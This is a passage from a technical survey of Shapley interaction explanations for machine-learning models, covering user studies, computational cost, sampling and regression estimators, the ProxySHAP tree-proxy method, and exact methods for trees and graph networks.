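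In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, participants saw a heat map of how two features jointly affect a prediction. Only a few could interpret it correctly, and one participant called it "less accessible to understand". Another found a display of age and body weight useful for judging the chance of diabetes. A heat map is harder to read than a single number for a pair because it shows a range of values. But it shows the model's predictions directly, whereas a reader of a Shapley interaction has to know what the index averages and which larger interactions it includes.

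Experts may still want to see interactions. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that domain experts prefer to see them, for example between systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The paper's own tool adds one feature at a time. For bike rentals, it starts with a curve of demand by hour, which peaks at rush hour. Restricting the data to weekends replaces those peaks with one in the afternoon, and the user can then restrict it further to winter weekends. The screen shows at most three curves: the original, the previous step and the current one. A user can therefore explore an interaction among many features without crowding the display further, although the order in which they add features affects what they see.

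Kleinau and colleagues evaluated how helpful and usable this tool is in a study with machine-learning experts. Neither this study nor *EUCA* compares people who receive Shapley values with people who receive Shapley interactions of order 2 or higher, so neither shows whether the extra numbers help people predict what a model will do or make better decisions with its help.

Muschalik and colleagues warn that displaying higher-order interactions may cause "information overload" and lead users to misinterpret explanations. They add that wider practical use may require evaluations with people. Participants in *EUCA* suggested a partial remedy, which was to let them choose which pairs of features to look at. Because there are so many pairs, the paper recommends that software suggest the ones with significant interactions first.

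## The cost of computing higher orders

Computing the interaction values of pairs exactly generally takes 2ⁿ model calls for n features, one for each coalition. The formula for the Shapley interaction index (SII) gives every coalition's output a nonzero weight, so changing any single output changes the result, and we cannot skip any call if we know nothing about the model. At 10 milliseconds per call, 10 features take about 10 seconds, 20 features take about 3 hours and 30 features take about 124 days.

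The explanation order hardly affects the number of model calls needed for exact values, because the same 2ⁿ outputs are enough for every order. One exception is Shapley–Taylor, whose values below the top order are Möbius interactions of small groups, so at k = 2 its values for single features need only n + 1 calls. For all other values, an analyst with 30 or more features usually has to estimate from a sample of coalitions, and the order then matters a great deal.

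### The checkerboard test

Even an analyst who evaluates every coalition may get inexact values. Under the interventional rule, a coalition's output is an average over the values that the absent features take in the data, and this average is imprecise when the number of data points is limited.

Bordt and von Luxburg tested the effect of this imprecision in 2023 with a checkerboard function. The function divides the range of each feature into equal intervals, like the rows and columns of a board, and outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether the sum of the interval numbers is even or odd. If the number of intervals is even and one of the board's features is absent, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the average output is 0.5. The game therefore has a single interaction, among all the features of the board.

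One experiment computed explanations of order 10 for boards with 2 to 10 dimensions, using between 100 and 1,000,000 data points for each average. With few data points, the estimates showed effects for smaller groups of features that actually have none. On the three-dimensional board, these spurious effects vanished as the number of data points grew, and the estimate of the true interaction became precise. On the seven-dimensional board, the estimates reliably detected the interaction but remained imprecise even with a million data points.

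We can work out why seven dimensions are so much harder than three. An average of N zeros and ones is typically off by 0.5/√N, and Möbius interactions amplify such errors, by a factor of about 2^(s/2) for a group of s features. The three-dimensional board has 6 smaller groups that can pick up spurious effects, and the seven-dimensional board has 126. The true interaction has a size of 0.5 on both. If all coalitions use the same data points, the expected sizes of the spurious effects add up to:

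| Data points per average | Three dimensions | Seven dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.19 |

Bordt and von Luxburg found the same problem in a real model, the nearest-neighbour classifier for commuting times. With 500 data points per average, the effects of single features were precise, but the explanation contained spurious effects among groups of four and five features. With 5,000, the plot looked almost the same as with all 133,549, although many of the small interactions were still imprecise.

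### Sampling coalitions

The older estimators follow the definitions directly, drawing a random order in which features arrive and computing discrete derivatives along it. For the SII, as Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues explain in *SVARM-IQ* (2024), each order contributes only to the estimates for groups whose members arrive consecutively. With 20 features, each order covers 19 of the 190 pairs and 18 of the 1,140 triples. For Shapley–Taylor, each order gives a derivative for every group, but computing the derivative for a group of size k requires 2ᵏ model outputs.

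Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, found a way to use every call for every group. They rewrite the index as a weighted sum of outputs instead of derivatives. For the SII, this gives

SII(S) = Σ w(T) · ν(T), summed over all coalitions T

w(T) = (−1)^(|S|−r) / [(n − |S| + 1) · C(n − |S|, |T| − r)]

where r is the number of members of S that are in T. In the four-feature game, only the full set has an output, and its weight for a pair is 1/3, so each pair gets 12/3 = 4 as before.

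Only the weights depend on the group S, so each output contributes to the estimates for all groups. The algorithm draws coalitions at random, multiplies the output for each by its weight, divides by the probability of drawing that coalition, and averages the results. The estimates are correct on average and converge to the exact values as the sample grows. With different weights, the same algorithm estimates Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap.

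Estimates of k-Shapley values and Shapley–Taylor indices also have the correct sum, so the sum is useless for checking their accuracy. It can be correct even if every individual estimate is far off.

### Why larger groups are noisier

Dividing by a small probability makes the estimates noisy. Suppose there are 20 features, and we first draw a size from 0 to 20 and then a coalition of that size. If S is a pair, we draw the coalition of all features outside S on average once in 3,990 attempts, and its output enters the average multiplied by 210. If S is a triple, we draw the corresponding coalition once in 23,940 attempts, and the factor is 1,330.

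Thies and colleagues derive how quickly this noise grows. When V is the largest output in absolute value and q is the number of sampled coalitions, the variance of an SII estimate is at most a constant times

V² · log n / q for single features, and V² · n^(k−1) / q for groups of k features, with k at least 2

They also prove that no better bound of this form is possible, using a game whose output is 1 for every coalition. This game has no effects at all, so every value should be 0. Their exact formula for the variance gives these errors for 20 features:

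| Group size | Typical error with 10,000 samples | Samples needed to match the error for single features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 76,000 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 523,000 |

At order 3, sampling this precisely requires half of all 1,048,576 coalitions, so it saves little over an exact calculation.

SHAP-IQ reduces the noise in two ways. It subtracts ν(∅) from every output first, which would remove the noise from this game but would barely reduce it for an OR model of 20 features, which outputs 1 for every coalition except the empty one. SHAP-IQ also evaluates all of the smallest and largest coalitions when the number of calls allows it, so the estimate doesn't depend on drawing them by chance.

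The SVARM-IQ algorithm of Kolpaczki and colleagues goes further by sorting the coalitions for a pair into strata, according to which of the two members they contain and how many other features they contain. With 20 features, this gives 4 · 19 = 76 strata. The SII is a sum of the average outputs in these strata, with positive and negative weights. The algorithm estimates each average separately, so the result no longer depends on how often each stratum is sampled. In the game whose output is always 1, every average is exactly 1, so the weighted sum is 0 as soon as each stratum has one sample.

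Each sampled coalition belongs to one stratum of every pair, so a single call still improves all 190 estimates. But a group of k features has 2ᵏ · (n − k + 1) strata, or 144 for a triple, so a fixed number of calls leaves fewer samples for each average at higher orders.

### Estimating by regression

Faith-Shap is the best fit to the whole game, so Tsai and colleagues estimate it by making the same fit to a sample of coalitions. They draw the coalitions with probabilities proportional to the Shapley weights. In 2022, they counted how many calls each index needed for the average squared error of its pair values to fall below 0.001:

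| Task | Features | All coalitions | Faith-Shap | Shapley–Taylor | SII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 15 | 32,768 | 887 | 2,781 | 3,960 |
| Predicting the success of a bank's marketing calls | 17 | 131,072 | 894 | 7,368 | 10,422 |

These numbers reflect differences between estimation methods as much as between indices. Tsai and colleagues estimated the other two indices from random orders of arrival, and SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ have since provided better methods. Tsai and colleagues' regression also included a penalty that pushes small values towards zero, which helps when few pairs interact strongly. The test covered only pairs, so it is not evidence that 900 calls would be enough at order 3.

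*KernelSHAP-IQ* extends regression-based estimation to the SII. It fits one group size at a time, as described earlier, but uses sampled coalitions and replaces the infinite weights with very large ones. The separate steps are necessary because the estimates from a simpler version, which fits all group sizes at once, do not converge to the SII however many coalitions it samples.

Regression uses each call efficiently, but it has to estimate a coefficient for every group of features. With 100 features, those groups include 161,700 triples. Without a penalty or some other assumption, the fit needs at least as many calls as coefficients.

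### ProxySHAP: explaining a substitute model

ProxySHAP, the method that Thies and colleagues introduced in 2026, avoids this problem by fitting decision trees instead of a coefficient for every group. It has four steps:

1. Sample coalitions and call the model for each one.
2. Train a set of decision trees, the proxy, to predict the output from which features are present.
3. Compute the interactions of the proxy exactly.
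4. Where it helps, estimate the interactions in the proxy's errors and add them.

The third step is possible because a tree is a simple kind of game. Each leaf has a value c, and a coalition reaches the leaf if it contains every feature in a certain set R and none in another set L. A leaf affects the SII of a group S only if all members of S are in R or L. Its contribution is then

c · (−1)^u / [(a + b + 1) · C(a + b, a)]

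where u is the number of members of S in L, and a and b are the numbers of other features in R and L.

For example, the two-feature game from the first section is a tree with four leaves, whose values are 0, 4, 2 and 12. For the pair, a and b are both zero, so the interaction is 12 − 4 − 2 + 0 = 6. For feature 1, each leaf has one other feature and has weight 1/2, with a minus sign if feature 1 is absent. Its Shapley value is therefore 12/2 + 4/2 − 2/2 − 0/2 = 7.

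A sum over leaves takes little time, and groups of features that never occur together on a path get zero automatically. Butler and colleagues' ProxySPEX also fits trees, but it converts them to Fourier terms, whose number can grow as 4ᵈ for trees of depth d, so it drops the smallest terms. Extracting interactions directly from the trees was between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast as going through Fourier terms, except for some very shallow trees at order 3. Direct extraction also works for k-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap if the formula applied to each leaf is changed.

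### When to correct the proxy

The interactions are exact for the proxy, but the proxy only approximates the game. The fourth step uses linearity, by which the SII of the game equals the SII of the proxy plus the SII of the game minus the proxy. ProxySHAP estimates the last term from the same sampled coalitions, using the weighted sum from SHAP-IQ. If the proxy fits well, these differences are much smaller than the game's outputs, so the estimate is much less noisy than one made from the outputs directly.

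The correction removes a systematic error but adds random noise, which grows with the interaction order. Thies and colleagues measured the net effect on 32 tabular datasets. For Shapley values, the correction generally improved the estimates. For pairs, it helped with as many as 90 features if the sample was large. For triples, it made the estimates worse above 30 features, even with large samples.

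Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the number of samples is far greater than n^(k−1). Without the correction, the method worked on datasets with more than 1,000 features. The variance bound does not strictly cover the method as they use it, because the correction reuses the coalitions used to train the proxy. But using separate coalitions for the two steps made the estimates worse.

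### Results on 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ, ProxySPEX and sampling random orders of arrival. They used 54 datasets, including tables, text, images and molecules, most with between 12 and 1,776 features. They usually explained 30 predictions per dataset and measured the squared error relative to the size of the true interactions. Some version of ProxySHAP had the lowest error in most cases, often by several orders of magnitude.

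The main exception was pairs of features in datasets with roughly 30 features, where KernelSHAP-IQ could be more accurate with enough model calls. A proxy that fits coefficients for all groups of features, instead of fitting trees, was also more accurate on some datasets, but it became too slow with many features or at higher orders.

Some of the comparisons may favour ProxySHAP. Measuring error requires the true values, and for tables with more than 25 features these were available only because the explained model was itself a set of trees. Such a model may be unusually easy for a tree proxy to imitate. This cannot explain the whole result, because ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of model, including image classifiers and networks for molecules. ProxySPEX usually searches for good settings, but here it used the same default trees as ProxySHAP. That makes the comparison of the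 two extraction methods cleaner, but it may understate how well ProxySPEX can perform in practice.

The errors also don't capture the problem from the checkerboard test. For the larger tables, each output was an average over only 50 data points, and the errors were measured against the exact values for those 50. Another 50 would give a somewhat different game, so an estimator can reproduce the first game perfectly and still produce interactions that a larger sample would not support.

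Shallow trees worked best for the proxy when there were few calls, and deeper trees helped only when there were many. For datasets with more than 1,000 features, Thies and colleagues recommend 2,000 trees with a depth of 3. Such a proxy cannot represent interactions among four or more features, so without the correction, their estimated SII is always zero.

### When exact computation is feasible

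Some models have a structure that makes most of the 2ⁿ calls unnecessary. If the explained model is itself a set of decision trees, we can read off its interactions in the same way as those of a proxy. Under the interventional rule, we take one data point at a time to fill in the absent features. For each leaf, we check every split on the way to it:

- If only the explained case goes towards the leaf, the feature must be present.
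- If only the data point does, the feature must be absent.
- If both do, the feature does not matter.
- If neither does, no coalition reaches the leaf.

This gives the sets R and L, which are then used in the formula above. TreeSHAP-IQ, an earlier algorithm by Muschalik and colleagues, also computes exact interactions of any order for trees, but it handles absent features differently. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases took each one. Its values can therefore differ from interventional ones, although both are exact.

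Graph neural networks allow a similar shortcut if their readout is linear. In such a network, atoms interact only if some atom receives information from all of them. GraphSHAP-IQ, the algorithm in Muschalik and colleagues' 2025 paper, therefore runs the network only for coalitions that fit inside a single atom's neighbourhood. These outputs are enough to compute all the Möbius interactions, and from those every index at every order.

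In a chain of 30 atoms, a network with two layers passes each atom information from at most five atoms, itself and two on either side. Only 432 coalitions fit inside at least one of these neighbourhoods, compared with about a billion in total. For the real 30-atom molecule with NO₂ groups, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 model calls. The saving shrinks with each added layer because the neighbourhoods grow.

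*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) offers an alternative for graph models without a linear readout. It treats the 2ⁿ outputs as one table and approximates that table with a tensor network, a set of small tables linked together. Each atom has its own table, and the links follow the bonds of the molecule. The number of entries grows in proportion to the number of atoms, as long as the number of bonds per atom and the capacity of each link stay fixed. A sample of coalitions is enough to train the network.

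The Shapley values and interactions of the tensor network then follow without further sampling. If every feature is present with probability x, the expected derivative of a group is a polynomial in x. A few evaluations determine this polynomial, and its average over x from 0 to 1 is the group's SII.

These values are exact for the tensor network but not for the original model. If every output of the tensor network is within ε of the true one, the SII of a group of k features can be off by up to 2ᵏ · ε, because each derivative combines 2ᵏ outputs.

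The estimates also became less accurate at higher orders. On two sets of molecules with up to 20 atoms, their average cosine similarity to the exact values (1 means perfectly proportional) was 0.998 and 0.993 for single atoms, and 0.961 and 0.969 for pairs. In another experiment, the similarity for triples was only 0.48 with uniformly drawn coalitions, and 0.91 after adding coalitions that differ only in a few bonded atoms.

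When GraphSHAP-IQ applies, it seems the better choice. On 20 small molecules, training a tensor network and computing one explanation took 197.8 seconds, while GraphSHAP-IQ took 11.6. For 100 explanations of the same molecule, Heidari and Rabusseau measured 406.7 seconds for the tensor network and 1,158.1 for GraphSHAP-IQ. But GraphSHAP-IQ computes exact interactions, which are the same each time for a given prediction, so one could compute them once and store them.

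### More faithful in theory, less accurate as estimated

For Faith-Shap, a higher order never fits the game worse if the values are exact. Estimated values offer no such guarantee. In an ordinary regression with q sampled coalitions and p coefficients, the squared error on new coalitions is roughly q/(q − p) times that of the best possible fit, provided that whatever the fit cannot explain behaves like random noise. With 20 features, there are 211 coefficients at order 2 and 1,351 at order 3, including the constant. The error grows by these factors:

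| Sampled coalitions | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1.16 | 10.1 |
| 5,000 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| 20,000 | 1.01 | 1.07 |

With 1,500 model calls, an order-3 estimate is more accurate than an order-2 estimate only if the triples remove about 88% of the error that the pairs leave, but with 5,000 calls, removing a quarter is enough. In Muschalik and colleagues' 2024 measurements, most of the gain in faithfulness came from adding pairs, so with few calls an order-2 estimate will often describe the model better than an order-3 one. Penalties and tree proxies lower the number of calls needed, but only if the model has few large interactions or resembles a tree.

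An analyst can test this for a particular prediction by holding out some of the sampled coalitions and checking how well each order predicts their outputs. The result combines the effects of the order and the sampling noise. In Heidari and Rabusseau's experiments, the R² on held-out coalitions closely tracked the accuracy of the estimated values for single atoms and pairs. They warn, however, that interactions can be inaccurate even when this R² is high. This can happen when single features account for most of the output.
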